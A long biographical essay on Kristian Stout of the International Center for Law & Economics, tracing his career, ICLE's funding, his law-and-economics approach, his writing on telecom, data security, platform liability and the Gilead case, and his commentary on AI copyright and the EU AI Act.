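# Kristian Stout: career and path to AI policy

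## Education, early career and the post at ICLE

Kristian Stout is a lawyer and former technologist who directs innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Portland, Oregon. He writes on competition, telecommunications and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. Most of his signed commentary appears on Truth on the Market, a blog that ICLE's founder, Geoffrey Manne, helped to start. Both the blog and the centre use law and economics, the study of legal rules through the incentives they create and the resulting costs and benefits.

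People who follow AI policy read Stout mainly as a representative of that method and as a lawyer who first worked in software. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, hosted him on a podcast about AI training and copyright with the law professor Pamela Samuelson. TechConnectWorld's *Kristian Stout*, a conference biography, lists AI among his current subjects. Reporters also contact him, and ICLE's *Kristian Stout on CSMAC Appointments* reproduces his remarks to the trade paper Communications Daily about a federal spectrum committee. These invitations and quotations suggest that organisers and journalists think he is worth hearing, but they are poor evidence of how many people read his AI essays or whether any legislator has acted on them.

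### From software to law

The fullest account of his career is ICLE's *Kristian Stout*, a staff profile without a single date in it. He took a bachelor's degree at Rutgers University in New Jersey, worked as a web developer at Enterprise Solution Providers and as chief technology officer of SendAFrame.com, and later lectured in the computer science department at Rutgers. He also earned his law degree at Rutgers, and practised as of counsel at the Law Offices of Jeffrey Hoffman. ("Of counsel" is a title that American firms give to a lawyer who works with the firm but is neither a partner nor an ordinary associate.)

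Manne (2015), in *Truth on the Market Welcomes Kristian Stout as New Blogger*, credited him with more than ten years as a technology professional and entrepreneur, so he must have started by about 2005. The length of each job and the size of the companies are unknown, and he may have lectured before, during or after law school. As a web developer and chief technology officer, he would have known how software is built and sold, but none of his profiles mentions work on machine learning.

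The profiles also differ on his law school honours. ICLE lists cum laude, while the Federalist Society and TechConnectWorld list the higher distinction, magna cum laude. *Kristian Stout*, an older biography on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, also lists magna cum laude. These last three share whole sentences and probably derive from one text, so their agreement doesn't settle the question. The Federalist Society notes that its biographies usually come from the person described. ICLE's founder also wrote magna cum laude in 2015, so the centre has published both versions. The question remains open until Rutgers confirms which is correct, but the difference matters little.

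Nearly every version of Stout's biography lists fellowships at the Internet Law & Policy Foundry and at Rutgers's Eagleton Institute of Politics. Manne identified the second as a Governor's Executive Fellowship. He also mentioned Stout's seat on the editorial board of the Rutgers Journal of Law and Public Policy, his law licences in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and his place on the board of CodedByKids, a nonprofit that teaches technical subjects to poor children.

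Stout stayed in the software business after he became a lawyer. In 2015 he was a partner at A&S Technologies, a software services firm, and ICLE describes him as having been both partner and counsel there alongside his policy job, though it is unclear from the wording whether he still is. This is relevant to weighing his views on technology regulation because a partner in a software firm knows from experience what rules cost and also has a stake, however small, in keeping them light.

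### Joining ICLE

Stout joined ICLE in the first half of 2015 or not long before. The best evidence is Manne's notice of 8 June 2015, which describes him as "recently hired". His first title was associate director for innovation policy, covering data, privacy, telecommunications and intellectual property. Within about a year he was attacking federal plans for cable set-top boxes in posts preserved in Truth on the Market's *The Archives*. Manne said he brought "a fusion of technological-optimism and a belief in the power of free markets". The notice is useful as a record of Stout's outlook on arrival, years before he wrote about AI, though a welcome notice is bound to flatter.

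Stout was still associate director on 31 May 2018, according to ICLE's *Kristian Stout to Testify on Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform* (2018). The older ITIF biography lists him as director and as current chair of a working group on asset forfeiture, whose parent committee finished its term in 2021. He was therefore probably promoted between mid-2018 and 2021.

ICLE's address is in Portland, but Stout does not necessarily work there. He holds law licences in the eastern United States, and in 2021 an official committee listed him as a member from New Jersey.

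### Public appointments

Stout's best-documented outside role was on the New Jersey Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding agency that relies on volunteer advisory committees in the states. He sat on the committee whose term ran from 2017 to 2021 (U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, 2021). The committee studied asset forfeiture, the seizure of property that the authorities tie to a crime. According to its report, *Civil Rights Impacts of Civil and Criminal Asset Forfeitures in New Jersey* (2021), Stout proposed the topic, chaired the group that planned the inquiry, and was one of three members who oversaw the drafting.

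The report describes civil forfeiture, in which the state can sue a piece of property instead of its owner. The government only has to show that the property was more likely than not used in a crime, and the owner has no right to a lawyer. Many states let police keep most or all of what they take. Even if a state legislature tightens the rules, local police can pass a case to the federal government and receive up to 80% of the proceeds. The New Jersey Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights called this a profit motive. It recommended sending the proceeds to the state's general fund, requiring a criminal conviction in every case and ending civil forfeiture. The critics it cited ranged from the ACLU to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group.

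All nine members at the August 2021 meeting voted for the report, so its recommendations are the committee's and can't simply be attributed to Stout. He had made his own argument three years earlier, in testimony submitted to a New Jersey Senate committee on a bill that would have required police to report more about their seizures. His general point, a standard law-and-economics argument, was that "bad incentives exist" in the practice and lead to violations.

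Stout's other federal appointment is less well documented. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, set up a Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee, which it planned to run for two years. The FCC (2017) asked the committee to recommend ways to speed up high-speed internet access by reducing or removing regulatory barriers to investment. Manne served a two-year term on it from 2017. Stout's profiles at ICLE, ITIF, the Federalist Society and elsewhere list him as a member, but without dates or any description of his work there. He also sat on the board of the New Jersey Leadership Program.

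### ICLE and its founder

Geoffrey Manne came to policy research from antitrust law. According to a biography on file with the House of Representatives (ICLE, 2022), he was a research assistant to Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of law and economics, then practised at the firm Latham & Watkins and taught at Lewis & Clark Law School from 2003 to 2006. He left teaching for Microsoft's legal department, where he ran a programme that built ties with law-and-economics academics. He founded ICLE in 2009. He was its executive director for nearly a decade, and ICLE's *Geoffrey A. Manne* dates his presidency from 2018.

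The centre describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. Its legal name is International Policy Network US, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders. Julian Morris, who sits on ICLE's board, co-founded the International Policy Network in London, a think tank that promoted limited government and free markets until it closed in 2011. ICLE is nonpartisan in the sense that it backs no party, but it has a recognisable point of view, which its staff don't hide.

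Much of ICLE's work is organising the work of other people. ICLE's *About Us* reports more than eighty academic affiliates and research centers around the world. It offers affiliates occasional travel money, and awards of up to $2,500 per author when two of them publish together for the first time. Stout belongs to the smaller resident staff, which writes policy papers and files comments with regulators.

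### Who pays for the work

ICLE accepts no government grants, belongs to no university and does no "contract" research. Its support comes from affiliated institutions, "industry partners" and individuals, as ICLE puts it, without naming any of them. InfluenceWatch reports that the centre does not disclose its donors, and cites the tax filings of three organisations that gave to it:

| Donor | Year | Amount |
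|---|---|---|
| Charles Koch Institute | 2021 | $592,000 |
| Sarah Scaife Foundation | 2022 | $125,000 |
| Computer and Communications Industry Association | 2022 | $100,000 |

The first two are conservative or libertarian philanthropies. The third is a trade association of technology companies, which have a direct interest in the rules Stout writes about. The figures come from separate years and cover only donors that had to report their gifts, so they can't show what share of ICLE's budget comes from industry.

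The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies, objected to the line-up at a set of Federal Trade Commission hearings. In *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers*, the group called ICLE a Google-funded centre that had produced a long list of papers defending the company against antitrust claims. A companion study, *From the Data*, classed 113 of the Google-funded academic papers it had collected, more than a third, as antitrust work. At least 50 of those dated from 2011 to 2013, when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Google. One was an article by Manne and Joshua Wright, who later became a member of the commission.

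The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because antitrust scholars would have written about Google during a major antitrust investigation whether or not anyone paid them. The peak also came before Stout arrived, and the papers concern competition law, not AI. Still, the critics do show that readers have reason to ask about funding.

The closest ICLE comes to an answer is a general statement that its scholars and affiliates take up "the issues they believe to be most pressing" and that nobody commissions the results. In *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, Google defended its own side of such arrangements by naming disclosure among its funding principles and pointing out that it lists its policy fellowships publicly. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a company doesn't need to commission a paper if it can fund people who already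 agree with it, and the ban on contract research doesn't prevent that. Disclosure would at least let readers judge for themselves. When ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, hosted a discussion of conflicts of interest in antitrust scholarship, its editor began by stating where the publication's own money came from, but ICLE publishes no comparable list of donors.

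### The method: incentives and the cheapest precaution

ICLE credits the founding of law and economics to Posner, the economist Ronald Coase, the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, and Henry Manne, Geoffrey's father. They share the idea that a legal rule works somewhat like a price. If a rule makes an act more expensive, people will do less of it or find a way around the rule. The analyst therefore tries to predict what people will do under each rule. The best rule is the one with the lowest total of remaining harm, spending on precautions and the cost of running the system.

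Suppose an accident would cost $100, and either of two parties could prevent it, the first for $10 and the second for $40. Under the theory, the duty falls on the first party, called the least-cost avoider, because it can prevent the accident for less, regardless of who is to blame.

Coase's work explains why it matters which party the law makes responsible. Suppose a court wrongly puts the duty on the second party. That party could pay the first one $25 to take the precaution, and both would be better off. But the two would have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them, and economists call the expense of doing so transaction costs. If these exceed $30, the deal isn't worth making and the second party spends its $40. So the higher the transaction costs, the more it matters that the law assigns the duty to the right party at the start. This way of thinking is so habitual at ICLE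 that one of its senior scholars, in remarks collected in ICLE's *Research Programs*, joked about having an "institutional responsibility" to discuss Coase and transaction costs.

In real disputes, the court doesn't start with figures like $10 and $40 that would make the arithmetic easy, and the parties who know their own costs have every reason to exaggerate them. The principle can also strike people as unfair, because the likely victim has to pay if the $10 precaution is theirs to take.

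A separate choice is when the law should step in. Ex ante regulation sets requirements that a firm must meet before it acts or releases a product. Ex post enforcement imposes liability or penalties after a harm or violation, usually under general law. In the example, a regulator could order the first party to spend $10 before opening for business. Or the law could set no requirement in advance and make that party liable for the $100, and a sensible firm would then spend the $10 without being ordered to.

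The two approaches lead to different results once the accident is uncertain. If its chance is one in twenty, the expected loss is $5 and a $10 precaution wastes money. A firm facing only liability would skip the precaution, but the ex ante rule would require it anyway. This is the usual law-and-economics case for waiting. But if the chance is one in two, the expected loss is $50. A firm with only $15 can never lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $7.50, and it will skip the precaution even though it is worth taking. Liability also fails when victims can't trace the harm to its source, or when no payment could repair it. Which approach costs less depends on how likely and how large the harm is, and on whether the party responsible could be found and made to pay.

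## Writing on telecom, privacy and platform liability

Before Stout wrote about AI, he applied this reasoning to cable television, broadband, data security and online platforms. Most of that work opposes something a government agency wanted to do, but in his writing on platforms, he and two colleagues argued for more liability than American law imposes.

### The set-top box

In September 2016 Tom Wheeler, then chairman of the FCC, wrote to a congressman that 99% of American pay-TV subscribers rented their set-top boxes from their TV provider. He argued that the agency had yet to fulfil Section 629 of the Communications Act, which has required it since 1996 to promote competition in these devices.

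His first plan would have given rival device makers access to three streams of data: what was on, what each customer was entitled to watch, and the programmes themselves. The FCC said the plan would protect copyright agreements and channel line-ups. ICLE replied in comments to the agency that the rules went far beyond Section 629 and would harm the core of the pay-TV business.

Stout wrote about the copyright side of the dispute that August. The US Copyright Office had warned that the plan could disrupt the licences under which cable companies carry programmes. Annemarie Bridy, a scholar affiliated with Stanford, compared the Office's view to *Lochner v. New York*, the discredited 1905 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours as a violation of freedom of contract. In *No, The FCC Should Not Have the Power to Cancel Contracts*, Stout (2016) answered that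 a right to exclude people from using a work implies a right to let them use it on agreed terms, which is all a licence does. He wrote that a legislature may be free to interfere with contracts, but the FCC has only the powers Congress gives it, and Congress had not given it power over copyright.

Bridy also feared that the licences would bargain away fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, such as recording a programme to watch later. Stout replied that fair use is a defence and not a right. He compared it to insanity, which may excuse a defendant but doesn't entitle insane people to commit crimes. Mitch Stoltz, who had also written on the proposal, objected in the comments that self-defence is a defence too, and people still have a right to defend themselves. He pointed out that under the statute, fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". Stout conceded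 that fair use might be closer to a privilege. Stoltz's argument was stronger, since who has to prove a fact in court is a separate matter from whether the act was lawful. But another commenter pointed out that the FCC had never shown that its rules would permit only fair uses, and Stoltz's objection doesn't answer that.

In September, Wheeler revised the plan so that pay-TV companies would supply their own apps to other devices under a standard licence, with the FCC as a backstop. Manne and Stout (2016), in *Chairman Wheeler's new set-top box proposal*, accepted that this was an improvement but thought the licence could not work as promised. Programme owners negotiate different release dates, territories and limits on online viewing, and a single licence could honour all those contracts only if their terms were identical. They argued that the FCC would in effect be forcing owners to license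 their work on its terms, which only Congress can do.

They also denied that customers were overpaying. Cable prices per channel, including box fees, had fallen 2% since 1994, while consumer prices in general had risen 54%. They also argued that because nobody rents a box without buying the service, a company that lost its box fees would presumably charge more for the service. The per-channel figure makes the industry look better because customers buy channels in bundles, and a growing bundle can cost more each month while each channel gets cheaper. The second argument works only where cable companies compete hard for subscribers. The economist Benjamin Klein included that condition in the sentence Manne and Stout quoted from him, and many American households had few companies to choose from.

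The FCC pulled the plan from its agenda at the end of September. Techdirt's *A Massive Cable Industry Disinformation Effort Just Crushed The FCC's Plan* (2016) blamed lobbying and alleged that the cable and entertainment industries had paid most of the opponents on a list Comcast circulated. That allegation, even if true, wouldn't settle the copyright question. Stout expected Wheeler to press on and called the delay "but a bump in the road". Instead, Ajit Pai took over as chairman in January 2017 and dropped the proposal, so no court ruled on the copyright argument.

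### Net neutrality, deference and spectrum

Courts ruled repeatedly on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2015 the FCC put broadband under the rules for common carriers, such as telephone companies, and banned providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or selling faster delivery. The FCC argued that providers control the only route to their customers and could use it to favour their own services or those of companies that paid. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order in 2016.

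Stout objected to the judges' reasoning. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court precedent, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. He called the result "extreme deference" and treated it as a problem for the separation of powers. Defenders of *Chevron* replied that agencies know their subjects better than judges do and answer to an elected president. When the FCC proposed to repeal the order in 2017, ICLE filed comments and a follow-up notice that criticised how the agency had adopted it.

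The FCC repealed the order that December. In 2019 the same appeals court upheld most of the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC*, though it refused to let the agency bar states from making their own rules. The judges again relied on *Chevron*, the doctrine Stout had attacked. By 2023 a new FCC majority was preparing to restore the rules, which Stout called reviving a "warmed-over corpse". The agency restored them in 2024. Two months later the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, and in January 2025 another federal appeals court interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency and struck the rules down. Stout had argued for both outcomes, as had many other lawyers for years.

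Stout has continued his telecom work while writing about AI. In 2022 he wrote about the federal programme that funds states to extend broadband, which relates to his work on the FCC advisory committee. He argued that the programme would close the gap in access only if states spent the money efficiently. Several posts from 2026 concern spectrum, the radio frequencies that governments allocate among users. Stout criticised a European Commission proposal to reserve most of one satellite band for European operators. He supported the FCC in keeping every band under consideration for satellite services that connect directly to ordinary phones. He also backed ending the rule that no company may own television stations reaching more than 39% of households, but only alongside other changes.

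One of these posts, written before a Senate hearing, connects Stout's work on telecom and AI. He wrote that AI depends on communications networks and that the supply of airwaves may determine how far and fast the AI boom can go. The point about airwaves is plausible for AI on phones or in vehicles, but less so for data centres, which mostly connect by fibre.

### What counts as reasonable data security

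The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security under a law against unfair business practices. To call a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In practice, the agency asks whether a company's security was "reasonable". In *When “Reasonable” Isn’t*, Manne and Stout (2019) argued that the FTC had borrowed this word from negligence law without the analysis that gives it meaning.

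Their main example is LabMD, a small laboratory that screened patients for cancer. In 2008 a security company called Tiversa used a file-sharing network to find and download a file from a LabMD employee's computer. The file held personal information on about 9,300 patients. Tiversa then tried to sell LabMD its services, which Manne and Stout regard as a shakedown. LabMD refused and fixed the problem itself. The FTC investigated for more than three years and accused LabMD of failing to take reasonable precautions.

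An administrative judge at the agency ruled for LabMD, reasoning that injury is "likely" only if it is highly probable. The commissioners reversed him, holding that a low probability was enough if the possible injury was large.

Manne and Stout raised two objections. One was that companies couldn't know in advance what the FTC required. A researcher who reviewed 47 of its cases in 2014 identified 72 separate "reasonable" practices. A former commissioner described a leading federal security framework as fully consistent with the FTC's approach, but the five industry standards in that framework each covered between 21 and 66 of the 72 practices.

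They also accused the agency of inferring poor security from the breach itself. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have poor security, and that 20% of those suffer a breach each year, compared with 5% of the other 900. Breaches would then occur at 20 careless companies and 45 careful ones. A breach raises the chance that a company was careless from 10% to about 31%, but most of the companies with breaches did nothing wrong. An agency that treats the breach as proof has in effect adopted strict liability, which holds a company responsible however careful it was.

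The FTC denied doing this. It said that perfect security doesn't exist, that a breach alone doesn't violate the law, and that its judgment depends on a company's size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. Its lawyer told the appeals court that businesses face the same uncertainty in tort law "all the time". Later research gives the agency some support. The Cyber Statecraft Initiative's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024) traces the FTC's idea of reasonableness to whether a company could foresee an attack, whether it had affordable defences available, and what the agency had done in earlier cases. These are close to the questions a negligence court would ask, but no such study was available to a small laboratory in 2008.

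Manne and Stout are more convincing about notice than about probability. In terms of expected loss, a small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution, much as the commissioners said. The administrative judge's reading fits the word "likely" better, but that is a statutory argument rather than an economic one.

In 2018 a federal appeals court set aside the FTC's order because the order told LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without prohibiting any specific act. The judges assumed without deciding that the negligence theory behind the case was sound, and Manne and Stout acknowledged that most of their objections remained unanswered. Lawfare's *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC* (2020) noted that the FTC had since dropped the word "reasonable" from its 2019 orders, but judged the replacement not much better.

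### Privacy: injury, necessity and a federal bill

Stout had already pressed the FTC on a related question in 2017, when it planned a workshop on "informational injury", meaning harm from the misuse or exposure of personal data. He agreed that the agency needed to define such harm but wanted it to explain whether and how it assessed causation. In their 2016 LabMD decision, the commissioners had counted the embarrassment of having one's medical tests disclosed as an injury in itself. Treating exposure as the injury makes the cause and the effect the same event, which leaves the FTC little to prove.

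However, a strict rule on causation would leave some fraud victims with no one to hold responsible. Someone whose card number leaks from three companies, for example, may never learn which leak led to the fraud.

Stout was also critical of broad privacy statutes. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a national privacy law, by 53 to 2. Its supporters wanted a single federal standard in place of a growing patchwork of state laws. Stout complained that it copied some of the worst flaws of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The full House never voted on the bill.

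In January 2023 he criticised a €390 million fine that Ireland's privacy regulator had imposed on Meta under the GDPR. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and Meta claimed one such basis, that processing data for personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram was necessary to perform its contract with users. The regulator rejected the claim after its European counterparts overruled its more lenient draft decision. Stout thought the regulators had misunderstood "necessity" and had harmed the advertising that pays for most online services.

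His economic point has some force, since a free service has to earn money somehow, but data processing can be necessary to the business without being necessary to the contract. Six months later, the EU's highest court took the narrower view in another case against Meta, holding that processing must be objectively indispensable to what the contract promises the user.

### A duty of care for platforms

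Section 230, a US statute from 1996, protects online services in two ways. It prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects a service when it removes material. Courts have read the first protection so broadly that a service is rarely liable for harm its users cause, even when it could have prevented the harm cheaply.

Stout's most detailed plan for changing this is in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, a 67-page ICLE working paper by Manne, Stout and Sperry (2021). They start from the principle that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The person who does the harm should normally be liable, but online that person may be anonymous or out of reach, and the platform may be the only party able to act. They think Section 230 gives platforms too little reason to do so. Their plan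 covers only conduct that is already illegal or that already gives victims grounds to sue. It leaves out proposals to make platforms carry conservative speech or delete misinformation, which they think the First Amendment rules out.

Their central change would make a platform's protection for user content conditional on taking reasonable care to prevent foreseeable illegal or harmful conduct by its users. What counts as reasonable would depend on the platform's size, its users and the cost of compliance, so YouTube would have to do more than a start-up. Defamation and similar claims about speech would fall under a more lenient rule, which would make a platform liable only if it left up content that it knew, or should have known, was defamatory. Platforms would keep their existing protection for removing material, and removing one post wouldn't prove that a platform knew about similar ones.

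Manne and colleagues admit that an open-ended duty could produce more lawsuits than most platforms could survive. So a government agency would convene a body of interested parties to certify standards of moderation. Suppose a seller on an online marketplace ships chargers that catch fire, and a buyer sues the marketplace. The case would go like this:

1. The marketplace answers the complaint by filing its certified practices.
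2. The judge dismisses the case unless the buyer has evidence that the marketplace didn't follow them.
3. The buyer has to give specifics, as in a fraud case, showing that the marketplace should have known of the danger, could have prevented it and failed to. The fire alone isn't enough.
4. Only a buyer who gets past this stage can demand internal documents, which is often the expensive part of a lawsuit.

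Government oversight of the system would expire after a time, leaving the courts to develop the duty case by case.

Stout attacked the FTC for enforcing an undefined idea of reasonableness, and two years later he proposed a duty of reasonable care. The proposal's certified standards largely explain the difference, because a platform could read them before anyone sued. A platform that adopted none would face much the same undefined standard he had objected to on LabMD's behalf, at least until courts had decided enough cases to clarify it.

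### Would platforms delete lawful speech?

Critics of such plans worry about "collateral censorship", in which a platform removes lawful speech to protect itself. If a platform earns a cent from a post that carries a one in 10,000 chance of a claim costing $1,000, the expected cost is ten cents, and the platform does better to delete the post. The post may be worth far more to its author and readers, but the platform doesn't collect that value.

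Manne, Stout and Sperry accept that this would happen to some extent, but reply that all law deters some speech, that even the most valuable speech isn't infinitely valuable, and that one has to weigh the loss against the harm prevented. They also argue that the comparison should be with the internet as it is, where some victims have no effective remedy. In a shorter version, ICLE's *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* (2021), they predicted "only modest immediate effects" on platforms if legislators carried out the plan properly.

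The outcome depends on quantities that are very hard to measure, and the authors say the last step is to hazard "a best guess of the net effect". The certified answer should help a good deal with claims about conduct, since a platform that follows the standards has little to gain by deleting more. It helps less with defamation. Once someone complains about a post, the platform arguably should have known, and it can't easily find out whether a restaurant review or an accusation against an employer is true. Deleting the post is the safe choice, so anyone who dislikes a post has a reason to complain. In 1997, a federal appeals court gave much the same reason for refusing to make platforms liable once they had notice.

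Economists and lawyers disagree about how much platform liability would chill speech. Sperry (2024), in *A Law & Economics Approach to Social Media Regulation*, treated collateral censorship as a real threat and thought users could usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Spier and Van Loo, in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, disputed that liability inevitably chills speech. They argued that economics doesn't justify a broad liability shield, because platforms can profit from bad actors and can now use automated tools to find them. Cheaper monitoring strengthens the case for imposing a duty on platforms, but tools that can find dangerous products may still be unable to distinguish false statements from true but unwelcome ones.

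### *Gonzalez* and *Taamneh*

The Supreme Court had a chance to narrow Section 230 in 2023. Relatives of people killed in Islamic State attacks had sued technology companies for hosting the group's material and recommending it to users. *Gonzalez v. Google* was about whether Section 230 covers recommendations, and *Twitter v. Taamneh* was about whether the companies had aided terrorism at all.

The Justice Department argued in *Gonzalez* that the statute protects a platform for hosting content but not necessarily for recommending it. In January Stout asked whether that distinction might guide reform. In March, on the day of a Senate hearing about *Gonzalez*, he wrote about *Taamneh* as a problem in the economics of intermediary liability, a service's responsibility for harm done by its users.

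That May the court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Taamneh*. It held that they had not knowingly given substantial help to an attack by running a service that terrorists used, with algorithms that treated their posts like any others. The justices added that the plaintiffs had identified no duty requiring platforms to cut off customers who used the service for illegal ends. They sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without interpreting Section 230. Manne, Stout and Sperry wanted to create a duty of that general kind, which the decision left to Congress or to later cases.

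### Where the duty stops: the Gilead case

Stout supported extending a duty of care to platforms, and later used similar reasoning about AI providers, but he opposed one that a California court had created for drug companies. Gilead Sciences sold an HIV drug called TDF. According to Justia's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, thousands of patients who suffered side effects claimed that the company had discovered a safer related drug, TAF, and held it back to protect its income from TDF. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal let them sue for negligence even though they didn't claim that TDF was defective.

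ICLE filed a brief asking the state's supreme court to reverse. In May 2026, the day after the argument, Stout wrote in ICLE's *With Gilead’s Reasonableness Standard, Side Effects May Vary* that the judges' questions had vindicated two of the group's concerns. He objected that the rule removed the need to prove a defect and would let juries second-guess research decisions years later. In its brief, ICLE also argued that Gilead couldn't have "known" TAF was better after early trials, because only 7.9% of drugs that enter the first phase of human trials win approval, and only about 15% of those that reach the second. It said a duty to sell what a company has already invented would discourage invention, because each discovery would bring a new risk of lawsuits.

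This parallels the complaint about LabMD, in that a jury that knows the outcome judges a decision made without that knowledge. The platform plan concerns harm on an existing service, with standards available in advance. The California rule would have covered a product nobody had yet sold, and companies had no comparable standard for when to speed up their research.

ICLE was less persuasive when it argued that the accusation was self-refuting because a better drug would have earned Gilead more money. The company expected over $1 billion in extra revenue if TAF proved superior, and its patent was moving closer to expiry in the meantime. But Gilead could still have gained by waiting. A company with two patented drugs may earn the most by selling the old one for as long as possible and then moving patients to the new one, which is roughly what the patients alleged.

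The California Supreme Court ruled for Gilead by six votes to one on 3 August 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules*. The majority held that drug makers owe users of a non-defective drug no duty of care in deciding whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one. The law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* that the reasoning relied heavily on the fact that TAF had not yet completed large-scale human trials or won approval. A company that shelved a fully tested and approved drug might therefore have a harder case to defend.

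## How he came to write on AI, from 2023

Stout's earliest known post on AI dates from 1 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It appeared on Truth on the Market between his post on the Justice Department's position in *Gonzalez* and his post on *Taamneh*. He kept writing about his other subjects too, returning to the FCC later that year.

Stout doesn't say in his posts or published remarks from these years why he began writing on AI, but it was probably because AI had begun to affect subjects he already covered. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images had begun to sue the makers of image generators, and intellectual property had been part of his job since 2015. Two federal agencies then asked for public comments on AI, and answering such requests is a large part of ICLE's work. Industry funding is a poor explanation for his initial position, which went against the AI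 companies.

His years in software probably made the subject more inviting, but he wasn't a specialist in machine learning. In his first post, he qualified his technical account with "from what I understand" and mistakenly called generative adversarial networks, a standard technique, "generated" adversarial networks.

### Copyright and image generators

That post, *A Few Questions (and Even Fewer Answers)* by Stout (2023), is about copyright and programs that make pictures from written descriptions. Many of these programs use a diffusion model, which developers train to remove random noise they have added to existing pictures. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture emerges. It usually no longer needs the original pictures, but the developers had to copy them for training.

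Stout thought this copying infringed copyright unless fair use excused it. OpenAI had told the US Patent and Trademark Office that training was "highly transformative", because people read or look at a work for enjoyment while a program only extracts patterns. Stout replied that the training software takes in a work to learn what makes it enjoyable. He relied on a 1994 ruling against Texaco, whose research scientists had photocopied whole journal articles. The appeals court held that the research purpose didn't make the copying transformative, and that Texaco could have bought licences. Stout considered only the first of the four fair-use factors, and acknowledged that a court weighing all four might still side with OpenAI.

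He was less worried about the pictures these tools produce. They can infringe if a user asks for a close imitation, or if the training data holds too many copies of one picture, but the process doesn't make infringement inevitable. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision on video recorders, a company whose tool has substantial lawful uses might escape liability for what its users do. He suggested that artists could opt in to training and collect a royalty whenever a user chose their style.

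ICLE reused whole passages of the post in *ICLE Comments on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, its filing to the US Copyright Office later that year, so Stout probably drafted at least those parts. ICLE also argued in the filing that nobody will license a picture that adds one cent of value to a model if negotiating the licence costs $20. It therefore suggested a federal right of publicity, which would let people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Developers could then pay artists when users drew on the artists' identities, instead of paying for every work in the training data. That would suit famous artists, but artists whose names nobody types would earn nothing, even if their pictures helped train the model.

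Courts have since answered part of the question. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. That June, two judges in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training language models with books. Both rejected two of Stout's main points by finding the training highly transformative and refusing to count lost licence fees for training as a harm.

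However, the judge in the Anthropic case held that fair use did not cover the company's library of pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. ICLE's filing had compared AI developers to art students who pirate their textbooks, a comparison that fits the pirated library much better than it fits training. The judge in the Meta case warned that authors could win with better evidence that AI output floods the market for their work. Copyright owners have brought more than 50 such cases in the United States, according to Dorrell's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, and people still disagree about how the law should apply.

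### One law for many technologies

In 2023 Stout also wrote about the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, in *The AI Act and Regulatory Overaggregation*. His premise was that "AI" refers to software tools with different methods and purposes rather than to a single thing, so he expected one statute for all of them to fit badly.

Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) developed the argument in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a filing to a US agency on AI accountability. They defined overaggregation as grouping loosely related subjects under an abstract term that hides their differences. "Privacy", for example, covers both the publication of intimate pictures and the sale of phone locations to bounty hunters, but the second can put someone in physical danger. American intellectual property law avoids the problem with separate statutes for patents and copyright.

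Their best example is predictive policing, the use of data to guess where crimes will happen or who will commit them. If police could get 80% of the same results with public data and spreadsheets, a ban on the AI version would leave the practice in place. If the practice itself harms people, the law should address it directly. In 2026 Stout extended this reasoning to the layers of AI systems.

The EU's defenders reply that the Act already distinguishes between uses. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace its structure to European product-safety law. The Act bans a few uses, puts strict duties on high-risk ones, and puts few or none on most others. Stout and his colleagues had warned that the Act might burden spam filters, but Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, writes that a spam filter would not face the strict duties that could apply to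 a system that screens job applicants.

The tiers resolve much of the objection, and the final definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. But Barichella (2025), who defends the EU's approach in a paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, still lists the difficulty of defining AI among the obstacles to regulating it.

Stout's objection is stronger against the rules for general-purpose models. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) argued that the risk-based approach was too limited for systems like ChatGPT. That June, the European Parliament voted to make developers of such models identify and reduce risks before release (Berkman Klein Center, 2023). These duties apply to the model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

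In *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, Stout (2024) found the Act's final text "less alarming" than the original proposal. He compared the Act's idea of "systemic risk" to the Hand formula in American negligence law, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Scale matters in both, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a $1,000 loss per use becomes an expected loss of $1 million over a billion uses.

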